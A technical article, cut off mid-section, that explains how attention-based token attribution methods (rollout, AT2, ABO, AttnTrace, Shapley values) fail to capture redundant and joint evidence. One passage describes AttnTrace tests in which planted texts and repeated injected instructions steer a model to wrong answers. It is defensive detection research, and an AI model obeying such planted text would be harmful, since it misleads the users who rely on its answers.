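# Limits of Per-Token Attention Attribution in Language Models

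## Attention, token scores and evidence that spans several tokens

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Token attribution methods aim to explain a model's output by giving each token, a small piece of the input, a number that represents its share of the credit. Laid over the text as colours, the numbers form a heat map that shows which words the method ranks highest, though these are not always the words that mattered most. Many methods take the numbers from attention, the part of the model that moves information from one place in the text to another.

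A heat map of this kind works well when one short piece of text determines the answer. Many answers depend instead on a negation, a comparison of two numbers, or a chain of facts. Whether one score per token can represent that evidence depends on what the scores measure, so this section begins with how they are computed.

### How a transformer moves information between tokens

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads. It can be a whole word or a smaller piece of one (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). For example, "spending" may be split into two tokens, "sp" and "ending" (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, 2023). A span is a run of consecutive tokens, such as a phrase or a sentence.

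The most common language models write one token at a time. Given the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_i$, the model computes $P(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i)$ for every token in its vocabulary. It selects one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation. Explaining an output therefore means explaining one or more of these probabilities.

The network that computes them is usually a transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers that starts out representing the token there. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this vector as a running total, to which each layer in a stack adds the output of an attention block and then that of a feed-forward block.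 After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that run side by side. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The product of the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ measures how well the two match. With $d_k$ for the length of the queries and keys, the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

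$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

and the head's result at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The sums stop at $i$ because a position in such a model cannot access later text. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the head takes a weighted average over positions. Another matrix maps the result back to full length, and the block adds the results of all its heads.

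An attention head's result is a weighted average of value vectors, so how much a token adds depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. In an example with invented numbers, the tokens are "not", "very" and "good", and the query at the position of "good" is (2, 0, 2, 0). The keys are (1, 1, 1, 0) for "not", (0, 1, 0, 1) for "very" and (1, 0, 0, 1) for "good". The dot products of the query with the keys are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by the square root of the key dimension, 4, gives 2, 0 and 1, and softmax turns these into the weights 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. If the value vectors are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (4, 0), the head's result is (1.07, 1.42). "Not" has by far the largest weight, but "good" contributes 0.98 of the 1.07 in the first component because its value vector is larger.

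Vaswani and colleagues apply the feed-forward block to each position separately and identically, so, unlike attention, it moves no information between positions. The block consists of two matrix multiplications with a step between them that sets negative numbers to zero. But by the time it runs, the vector at "good" already contains a contribution from "not", so the block can respond to the two in combination.

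A head in the second layer that gives a high weight to the position of "good" therefore picks up a mixture, some of which came from "not", so the weight applies to "good" in its context rather than to the word alone. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) made the same point in *Staying True to Your Word* about recurrent networks, an older kind of network that passes information along the text word by word.

A per-token score also has to combine many attention weights into one number. Even a network with 6 layers and 8 heads per layer, tiny by present standards, has 48 attention weights per input token for a single prediction. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that favours tokens with a strong attention link in layer after layer. The paper also points out that softmax weights become more nearly equal as the number of positions grows, which makes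 a sharp peak harder to find.

### Attribution, ablation and faithfulness

Attribution assigns credit for a model's output to parts of its input. Miglani and colleagues define an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input with $d$ features and returns $d$ numbers, one for each feature. If the features are tokens, these numbers are per-token scores, also called token saliency. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes them as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ estimates the importance of token $i$.

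Attention is one place to get such numbers. Ablation is another: remove or mask part of the input and measure the change in output. For a model $f$ and an input $X$, the ablation score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = f(X) - f(X_{\setminus i})$$

where $X_{\setminus i}$ is the input with feature $i$ taken out or replaced by a stand-in. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 with a word in place and 0.2 without it, the word scores 0.7.

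The choice of what to remove matters more than is apparent from the formula. Captum, the open-source library that Miglani and colleagues describe, lets the user choose the units. In their example, the prompt says that Dave "lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer", and the continuation is "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". Masking "Palm" alone would leave the name of a city that does not exist in Florida, and the model's behaviour on such odd text may be a poor guide to its behaviour on the original. They therefore treat "Palm Coast" as one unit and replace it with another city. They average over many combinations of such swaps and get scores for golf of 1.08 for the city, 0.76 for the occupation, 0.61 for the state, 0.47 for the name and 0.22 for the pronoun.

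Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against trusting an explanation because it looks sensible, as the list of Florida, lawyers and golf does. They distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. For attribution, faithfulness is how well the scores match what the output depends on. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction.

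They also use a thought experiment to show why user studies cannot settle the matter. In it, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

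Faithfulness is easily confused with plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder call an attention distribution faithful if it puts most of its weight on the words that a human reader would judge relevant to the decision. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this criterion measures plausibility, because a model may well reach its answer from words that no person would pick.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by ablation instead, and Sun describes two common tests. The comprehensiveness test removes the highest-scoring tokens and checks whether the model's confidence in its answer falls. The sufficiency test keeps only those tokens and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Both have the same weakness as the "Palm" example, because the cut-up text may be unlike anything the model normally sees. Sun treats them as specific diagnostic tests that need to be combined with other evidence.

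### Five ways a text can support an answer

Suppose a note reads "The parcel is in locker 7" and the question is which locker holds the parcel. The single token "7" is enough to answer it. Without that token the answer is lost, while removing any other single word does little harm.

Tokens are joint evidence when their combined effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the review "The soup was not bad", for example, "bad" alone suggests that the guest disliked the soup, and "not" alone suggests nothing in particular, but together they suggest that the guest mildly liked it. Such tokens need not be adjacent. In Sun's running example from fact-checking, a model compares a claim with a passage of evidence, and the phrase "the most populous county in the USA" in one text is useful only when combined with "Los Angeles County" in the other.

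Joint evidence can also be redundant. In "The meeting is on Tuesday. Please bring the forms. See you Tuesday," either mention of the day is enough, so deleting one changes nothing, but deleting both removes the answer. When deleting a token leaves the probability unchanged, the usual interpretation, given by Ferrando and colleagues, is that the token had no influence. Testing each "Tuesday" separately would therefore lead to the conclusion that neither had any influence.

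The problem also occurs in long documents with charts and tables. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found that for 19.5% of the 154 questions in their main sample, the document repeated a required fact outside the place that the benchmark lists as the source. They then gave four models six pages that contained such a copy. Of the initially correct answers, 41–56% stayed correct when the researchers masked the listed place but failed when they masked every known copy. Masks of the same size over random lines changed only 3.7–10.1% of answers. The samples are small (25 to 32 correct answers per model) and the researchers selected them to contain copies, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often this happens in general, but the direction is the same in all four models.

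Yuan and colleagues distinguish between masking one copy of a fact, which tests whether that copy is necessary, and masking all copies, which tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test can establish which copy the model used.

Evidence can also be diffuse, with many tokens each having a small effect. Consider the restaurant review "The bread was a little dry, the music somewhat loud, the waiter a bit short with us and the bill slightly high." The overall verdict is negative, and it would stay negative without any one of these complaints. The evidence for questions about a whole document can be similarly spread out. Yuan and colleagues set aside questions such as how many line plots a report contains, because no particular location answers them. Unlike removing one complaint from the review, removing one plot changes the correct answer.

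Deletion can be combined with the reverse test, which keeps one piece of evidence and removes the rest. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses this reverse test on models that take two inputs at once. It compares the model's answer to each input alone with its answer to both together. If only one input gives the same answer as the pair, that input was decisive. If both do, either was enough. If neither does, neither was enough alone. Deletion and the reverse test can be applied to pieces of text, with the question always left in place, and together they distinguish the four cases described so far.

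| How the evidence supports the answer | Delete one relevant piece | Keep only that piece |
|---|---|---|
| One token suffices ("locker 7") | Answer changes | Answer stays |
| Several tokens work only together ("not bad") | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Any of several tokens suffices (two Tuesdays) | Answer stays | Answer stays |
| Many tokens each count a little (the restaurant) | Answer barely shifts | Answer changes |

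Real inputs mix these patterns. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for sharing credit among the web sources behind an AI-written search answer, starts from the observation that these sources both complement and overlap each other.

The table does not show how evidence reaches the answer. Suppose a model reads "The key is in the blue bag. The blue bag is in the car" and is asked where the key is. It may first write that the key is in the blue bag and the bag is in the car, and only then answer "the car". *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) notes that the input evidence then contributes to the final token both directly and through the reasoning tokens in between. Sun describes two steps, in which the model generates a reasoning text $r$ from the input $x$ and then an answer from both. Scoring the last step alone may attribute the answer mostly to words that the model wrote itself. The intermediate step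 can also occur inside the model without appearing in the text. One layer can move information from "not" to the position of "good", and a later layer can use it there. An indirect route is compatible with every row of the table. The two sentences about the key and the bag, for example, are also joint evidence, because the answer needs both.

Heat maps rest on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently of each other. They do not endorse it, but they grant that heat maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) gives some reason to think the circumstances vary. It examines cases in which a model gave a wrong token a higher probability than the right one. In some, a heat map over the input shows the failure, in others only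 a graph of the model's internal steps does, and in the rest neither helps. In one case of the first kind, a small model's heat map lacked the negative score on the word "comma" that the correct output required, while the heat map for a larger model of the same family had it.

One number per token might show each of the five cases in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the tokens the answer depends on need only receive high scores, wherever they are. In the stronger sense, someone who has only the scores could tell "not bad" from the two Tuesdays, and a direct route from an indirect one.

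## How attention is turned into one score per token

Methods for combining a model's many attention weights into one score per token differ mainly in what they use besides the weights. The simplest methods average the weights. Others also use the value vectors, the results of ablations, or a search for the change in attention that would make the answer more likely.

### Averaging over heads

Suppose a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer has written an output $Y$ of $|Y|$ tokens. Let $a^{(l,h)}_{ji}$ be the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to input token $i$ when the model computes output token $j$. The average-attention score of token $i$ is

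$$s_i = \frac{1}{L H |Y|}\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{j} a^{(l,h)}_{ji}$$

These scores take almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the attention weights. They are never negative, so a token that counted against the answer looks the same as one that counted for it.

The average also counts all heads equally, although heads do different things. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, a report of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model listed all three of his field goals, at 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to those three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 gave high weights to words with no apparent connection to the question. A seemingly arbitrary token had the highest average score across all heads.

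### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers read attention weights as explanations well before large language models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the practice on models with a single attention layer. Most were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. The attention layer takes a weighted average of those vectors, and the model makes its prediction from that average. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge notes, answering questions, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

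If the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings from leave-one-out ablation, which deletes each word in turn, and from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For the BiLSTMs, the mean correlation with leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and the predicted class. With gradients it ranged from 0.08 to 0.47.

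Jain and Wallace also tested whether different weights lead to different predictions, as they should if attention explains the prediction. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and in many cases the prediction barely changed, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction almost the same (within 0.01 for text classification). In one negative film review, the original heat map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01, strongly negative, with both sets of weights.

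The main exception was predicting diabetes from discharge notes. Moving the attention did change the model's answer there, probably because a few words in such notes signal the condition almost by themselves. In the similar "locker 7" case, one short piece of text is enough.

Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the low correlation between attention and gradients, since its vector for each word may contain information from every other word. They replaced it with a layer that processes each word separately, and the correlation rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The largest increase, from 0.17 to 0.84, was on a question-answering task that requires two supporting facts. However, the simpler models were much worse at answering questions.

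Serrano and Smith published a related study the same year. Cohen-Wang and colleagues summarise it as finding that attention weights predict the effect of setting a weight to zero, but that gradients predict it better.

Jain and Wallace conceded two objections. The trained attention layer might hardly ever produce the alternative weights, and a prediction might have several valid explanations, so finding a second one would not refute the first. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter made much the same objections in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019).

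A low correlation also does not show that attention is the less accurate measure. Leave-one-out ablation gives both Tuesdays in the meeting note a score of zero. If attention highlights both, the two rankings disagree and attention is the better guide. Jain and Wallace did not claim that their comparison measures were correct, but they pointed out that these measures agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention. This agreement makes noise an unlikely explanation for the low correlations, but it does not show which ranking was right for a given text.

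The figures are weak evidence about current models, which have many heads in many layers and no recurrent network underneath. The suspected cause still applies to them, because transformer layers also mix information between positions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found average attention a poor guide to the effects of ablation in Phi-3.5-mini, and they cite earlier work in which it did well for some models and badly for others. Given these mixed results, it seems more useful to ask what one has to add to the attention weights before they predict what the output depends on than to ask whether attention is an explanation in general.

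### Rollout: following attention through the layers

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, deals with the mixing between layers. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, describe it, the method multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. With one matrix $A^{(l)}$ per layer, for example the average over its heads, the result is

$$R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

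The row of $R$ for the last position contains one score per input token.

The "not very good" example from the previous section shows what the product does. In the first layer, the position of "good" gave weights of 0.665 to "not", 0.090 to "very" and 0.245 to itself. Suppose that in a second layer it gives 0.8 to itself and 0.1 to each of the others. Its own vector is already a mixture of all three tokens, so 0.8 × 0.665 = 0.53 of the total goes back to "not" by that route. If "very" split its first-layer attention evenly between "not" and itself, the full rollout scores are 0.68 for "not", 0.12 for "very" and 0.20 for "good". Rollout therefore ranks "not" highest, whereas the second layer alone suggests that "good" matters most.

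Rollout recovers a contribution that the last layer alone doesn't show, but its output doesn't show the route. The 0.68 is the sum of what came from "not" directly, through "very" and through "good". The product also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, and it assumes that attention combines linearly from layer to layer, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a weakness in deep models. It also omits the residual connection, which carries each position's own vector past the attention block, unless one adds the identity matrix to each $A^{(l)}$ before multiplying.

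### Weighting by value vectors

The obvious way to include the value vectors is to multiply each attention weight by the length of its value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues did in 2020. In the example, the value vectors of "not", "very" and "good" have lengths 2, 1.41 and 4, so the weighted lengths are 1.33, 0.13 and 0.98, which puts the score for "good" much closer to the score for "not" than it was with attention weights alone.

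Length ignores direction, however, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each token's vector reaches in the direction of the result. Let $\tilde v_j$ be the value vector of token $j$ after the head has mapped it back to full length, and $o_i$ the result at position $i$. The contribution weight is

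$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, a_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = a_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the relative length of the value vector, and that vector's alignment with the result. Contribution weights add up to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. For a layer with many heads, $o_i$ is the sum over all heads, so the contributions of different heads are comparable.

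If the example's value vectors are treated as already mapped back, the contribution weights are 0.60 for "not", 0.07 for "very" and 0.33 for "good". If the value vector of "very" were (−1, −1) instead of (1, 1), its attention weight and length would not change, but its contribution would fall to −0.08. The contribution of "not" would rise from 0.60 to 0.71, although nothing about "not" had changed. A token's contribution weight therefore depends on the other tokens, but we can't tell from the weight alone which of them changed it.

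Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested several scores on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used each score to rank the tokens within each head, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Raw attention performed worst. Including vector length helped, and adding direction brought the largest improvement. The scores ranked in the same order on mathematics problems and web text, with a small deviation for one model.

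The researchers excluded attention sinks from these removals. A sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a lot of attention but carries little meaning. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token gets 71% of the attention on average, but its contribution weight is only 0.14. When the researchers allowed sinks to be removed, a ranking by raw attention put them at the top, and deleting them made the model collapse immediately.

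A token that contributes little can still be important to the model's predictions. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector, the predictions got steadily worse. This vector points slightly against the value vectors of the other tokens, and they argue that it cancels the combined effect of many small attention weights that would otherwise push the result in a meaningless direction. Even for a single layer, contribution weights, which describe how the result is made up, can differ a lot from the effect of removing one of the parts, which ablation measures. A score for the final answer also needs some way to combine the layers.

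### Adding ablations: AtMan and AT2

AtMan, a method that Deiseroth and colleagues published in 2023, intervenes on attention instead of reading it. It changes the attention scores of a token inside the model and measures the effect on the output. In outline, the score of token $i$ for an output $y$ is

$$\phi_i = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x,\ \text{attention to token } i \text{ lowered})$$

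This method leaves the text intact, so the model never has to read about a city called "Coast" because a token was removed. But it requires a separate run of the model for every token scored. If it lowers attention to one token at a time, it can also underrate information that appears twice, such as a repeated "Tuesday", because the model can still use the other mention.

The method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, called AT2, performs ablations once, in advance, and uses them to learn which heads to trust. It gives each head a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ and computes

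$$\tau_i = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\,\bar a^{(l,h)}_i$$

where $\bar a^{(l,h)}_i$ is the head's weight on token $i$, averaged over the output tokens. With equal coefficients, this is the plain average again. To score a sentence, one adds up the attention to its tokens before applying the coefficients.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 example prompts and the model's responses to them. They made 32 ablated versions of each example, giving every token a 50% chance of being hidden from all heads. They then chose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens followed the probability of the original response as closely as possible. This training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new response afterward takes less than half the time of a single run.

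Hiding about half of the text at once also helps detect redundant evidence. Suppose the model answers "Tuesday" whenever at least one of the two mentions is visible. It always gives this answer when the first mention is visible, but only about half the time when the first is hidden, because the second is then visible about half the time. Showing the first mention therefore makes the answer about 50 percentage points more frequent on average, whereas leave-one-out ablation would find no effect. AT2 learns from ablations of this kind, so its training rewards giving credit to both mentions, but the attention weights for a particular text may not contain enough information to do so.

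Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and on answers to questions about documents, using Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also tested it on a reasoning model, tracing the model's answers to its own earlier reasoning. One test removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measured how far the probability of the response fell. The other removed random sets of pieces and checked whether the sum of their scores predicted the effect. AT2 beat average attention and gradients on both tests, and it did about as well as methods that fit new scores for each prompt using many ablations.

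The test with random sets assumes additivity, because it predicts the effect of a set by summing the scores of its tokens. A good result means that these sums often predict well. It does not identify the prompts on which they fail, and an average over hundreds of examples can be good even when the sums fail on a minority of them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to discard passages before the model answered questions that need facts from two passages. This improved the answers more than selecting passages by average attention did. The method works as long as both necessary passages rank near the top, even if the scores don't show that the answer required the two together.

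### ABO: searching for the attention that favours the answer

Zhang and colleagues propose Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), a method that grew out of an experiment with contradictory statements. They hid three statements in a long text, each giving a different password to an imaginary zone ("Yin", "Vin" and "Kin"), and asked the model for the password. The model tended to choose the first. When they added a growing bias to the attention scores of the second statement, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the answer changed.

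The bias $\alpha_j$ is added before the softmax, so for query position $i$ and token $j$, the score $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ becomes $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k} + \alpha_j$. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, this multiplies the token's weight by $e^{\alpha_j}$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. In the "not very good" example, a bias of 1 on "good" raises its weight from 0.245 to 0.468 and lowers that of "not" from 0.665 to 0.468.

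ABO turns this lever into an attribution method. Each input token gets one bias, which all heads in all layers share, and an optimiser searches for the biases that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = -\log P_\alpha(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

Here $P_\alpha$ is the probability of the output token $y$ with the biases in place, and $\sigma(\alpha) = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$ maps each bias to a value between 0 and 1. The first term rewards biases that make the answer more likely. The second is a sparsity penalty, meant to keep the biases of irrelevant tokens low. The scores are the learned biases alone, without the original attention weights.

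An ABO score therefore describes what would happen if the model paid more attention to a token. Zhang and colleagues also tried separate biases for each head and layer, but the results were no more accurate and the optimisation became unstable. A shared bias cannot represent a token that helps through one head and hurts through another.

They also took 50 school mathematics problems that a reasoning model had got wrong by misreading a word, such as "remaining" in "25% of the remaining". A positive bias on the misread words corrected 45 of the answers. This is good evidence that attention affects answers, but the experiment does not test the scores that ABO computes, because people picked the words.

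We can derive from the loss how the penalty treats redundant passages, though Zhang and colleagues do not report this result. Suppose two passages state the same fact, and that fact is enough to determine the answer. For simplicity, assume that each passage is a single token, that both tokens start with the same attention score, and that the answer depends only on their combined attention. If all other biases are fixed, the combined attention depends on the two tokens' biases only through the sum $e^{\alpha_1} + e^{\alpha_2}$.

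If both biases are 0, the sum is 2 and the two tokens add $\lambda(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12) = \lambda$ to the loss. Setting $\alpha_1$ to 0.69 and making $\alpha_2$ strongly negative gives the same sum, so the answer is just as likely, but the penalty is only $\tfrac23\lambda$. The same holds for any other sum, because $\sigma(\alpha) = e^{\alpha}/(1+e^{\alpha})$ rises more slowly as $e^{\alpha}$ grows, so one large share adds a smaller penalty than two equal ones. The loss is therefore lowest when one passage gets all the credit and the other gets none. Which passage gets the credit could depend on small differences between them or on the random starting values.

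In practice the effect may be weaker. Zhang and colleagues run the optimiser for only 50 to 200 steps, with a typical step size of 0.01, so a bias may not move far enough to reach the extreme. If every token in the prompt has a bias, subtracting the same number from all the biases also lowers the penalty without changing any attention weight. The loss then has no minimum at any finite setting, so the scores depend partly on when the search ends. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary from run to run. Their contradictory messages lead to different answers, so that experiment does not show what happens with two copies of the same message.

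### The needle-in-a-haystack test

To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues needed prompts for which the right attribution is known. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one short message in a long irrelevant text. The prompt starts with general instructions, continues with the text and the hidden password, and ends with the question. After checking that the model answers correctly, they compute a score for every input token. The hit ratio is the share of the total score that lands on the instructions, the hidden message and the question:

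$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score on instructions, message and question}}{\text{total score}}$$

They averaged it over prompts with the message at points from 10% to 90% of the way through. The results below are percentages for prompts of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. "Uniform" gives every token the same score.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B, 1K tokens | LLaMA2-7B, 4K tokens | Mistral-7B, 1K tokens | Mistral-7B, 10K tokens |
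|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 7.50 | 1.88 | 7.20 | 0.72 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 2.28 | 10.22 | 1.17 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 4.34 | 20.22 | 3.12 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 6.62 | 20.43 | 5.59 |
| ABO | 41.75 | 18.83 | 45.34 | 15.43 |

ABO has by far the best results and was also ahead on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, but more than half of its total score falls on irrelevant text at 1,000 tokens, and about 85% at 10,000. In one AT2 heat map, much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

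The hit ratio declines with length because the relevant tokens make up a smaller part of a longer prompt, but it rises relative to the uniform value. On Mistral-7B, AT2's hit ratio goes from 2.8 times the uniform value at 1,000 tokens to 7.8 times at 10,000, and ABO's goes from 6.3 to 21 times. In the longest prompts, a relevant token still gets about 25 times the ABO score of an irrelevant one on average, but the small scores of some 9,900 irrelevant tokens add up. The highest-scoring words may therefore still be a good guide to what is relevant, but reading the scores as shares of credit is badly misleading.

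The measure counts any score on the opening instructions as correct, so a method can do better by giving high scores to the start of the prompt, where attention sinks usually are.

This is also the easy case for a per-token score, since a single message contains the answer and the model only has to copy it. Zhang and colleagues state that their test mainly covers such retrieval-style prompts and that multi-step reasoning and dialogue remain to be tested, although they separately test token removal on a set of multi-step questions. If the methods give most of their score to the wrong tokens here, there is little reason to expect them to do better when the evidence is spread out.

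### Several texts that are each sufficient

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) try to find texts that someone has planted in a long document to manipulate a model. They examine prompts in which several texts could each have produced the answer. Planted texts often repeat the same message, which makes them a good test of redundant evidence. Each score covers a passage or a block of about 100 words but is computed from attention to tokens.

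Attention spreads out in such cases. Wang and colleagues consider $m$ tokens that could all lead the model to the same output and derive an upper limit on the largest attention weight that any of them can have:

$$a_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1+(m-1)\exp\left[-\lVert q\rVert\sqrt{2m\,\lambda_{\max}/d}\right]}$$

Here $q$ is the query, $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how much the keys of the $m$ tokens differ. If the keys are identical, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 0 and the limit becomes $1/m$, so two copies get at most half the attention each and ten copies at most a tenth. If the keys differ widely, the limit is close to 1 and restricts the weights very little. When the researchers added more planted texts while keeping the total length fixed, the largest weight fell.

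Attention divides the credit among the copies, while leave-one-out ablation gives each one a score near zero. Attention's failure is milder, although each copy's score may still be hard to distinguish from the background.

AttnTrace makes two changes to average attention. It first scores each text by its five most-attended tokens instead of all of them, on the grounds that the rest mostly add noise. It then draws 30 random samples, each with 40% of the texts, computes the scores within each sample, and averages them:

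$$\text{score}(C_t) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[C_t \in \mathcal{C}^{(b)}]\; e(\mathcal{C}^{(b)}, C_t)$$

where $B$ is the number of samples, $e$ is the average attention to the top five tokens of text $C_t$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the text is in sample $b$ and 0 otherwise. If five of 50 texts are copies, a sample contains two of them on average, so each has less competition for attention.

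Wang and colleagues planted five texts per question, each able to produce the same wrong answer, and used each method to pick the five most responsible texts. On questions from HotpotQA, a common question-answering dataset, 95% of the texts picked by AttnTrace were planted ones, compared with 75% for average attention, 66% for AT2, and 27% for leave-one-out ablation. In another test, they inserted the same instruction five times into long documents. Leave-one-out ablation scored 17%, the reverse test of keeping only one text scored 94%, and AttnTrace scored 99%. Low scores for leave-one-out ablation are expected when evidence is redundant.

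More surprisingly, AT2 beat average attention on the repeated instructions but did worse on the planted facts, in all three datasets. Wang and colleagues suspect that the most useful heads differ from task to task, so coefficients learned on one kind of prompt may not suit another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that the choice of training data mattered little, but they tested ordinary documents without planted texts.

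Wang and colleagues also tried pairs of texts that work only together. One text gives a false fact and attributes it to a magazine, and the other tells the model to answer from the magazine. AttnTrace found 99% of these texts, while a much slower method that tests combinations found 91%. One reason is that AttnTrace supplies the model's original output and measures attention to the input, even in samples that lack half of the pair, where the model might not have written that output.

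However, the list of responsible texts looks the same in both experiments. AttnTrace gives high scores to two copies when either would have been enough, and also to two texts that are useful only together. It meets the weaker of the two standards from the previous section because it finds the evidence wherever it is, but its scores do not show whether removing one text would change the answer.

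## Why one score per token cannot record joint evidence

AttnTrace gave high scores to two copies of the same message, and also to two texts that work only in combination. More accurate attention weights would not have distinguished these cases, because any method that gives each token a single score has the same problem. The problem arises even in a text with only two relevant tokens.

### The output as a function of the tokens left in place

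For a given prompt and output, let $N$ be the set of $n$ tokens to be scored. For every subset $S$ of $N$, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the tokens in $S$ stay in the text and the others are removed. The output can be the probability of an answer or its logarithm. The question always stays, so $v(\varnothing)$ is the output for the question alone and $v(N)$ is the output for the whole text. The same formulas apply when the units are sentences or passages.

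The leave-one-out score is the ablation score from the first section in this notation:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Computing this score exactly takes $n+1$ runs of the model, one for the full text and one for each deletion. *AttriBoT* (2024) presents several ways to approximate it with less compute, using the log-probability of the model's whole response as $v$.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average amount that a token adds when the tokens enter the text in random order, each at its own place:

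$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$. Shapley values always add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, and two tokens with the same role get the same value. Computing them exactly requires all $2^n$ subsets, or 64 runs for six passages and over a million for 20, so most methods use a sample. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to documents retrieved by a search system. It acknowledges that one step of its analysis treats the documents as independent, which is unrealistic because documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap.

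The interaction of two tokens is the part of their joint effect that remains after subtracting their separate effects. With $v(1)$ for the output when only token 1 is present and $v(12)$ for the output with both, it is

$$I_{12} = v(12) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\varnothing)$$

An explanation is additive if it predicts $v(S)$ by starting from $v(\varnothing)$ and adding the scores of the tokens in $S$. For two tokens, an additive explanation can be exact only if the interaction is zero. For 20 tokens, it uses 21 numbers to predict 1,048,576 outputs.

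### AND, OR and XOR

Three short texts, each with two relevant sentences, show what one score per token cannot record. Suppose the model answers perfectly, so every probability is 0 or 1.

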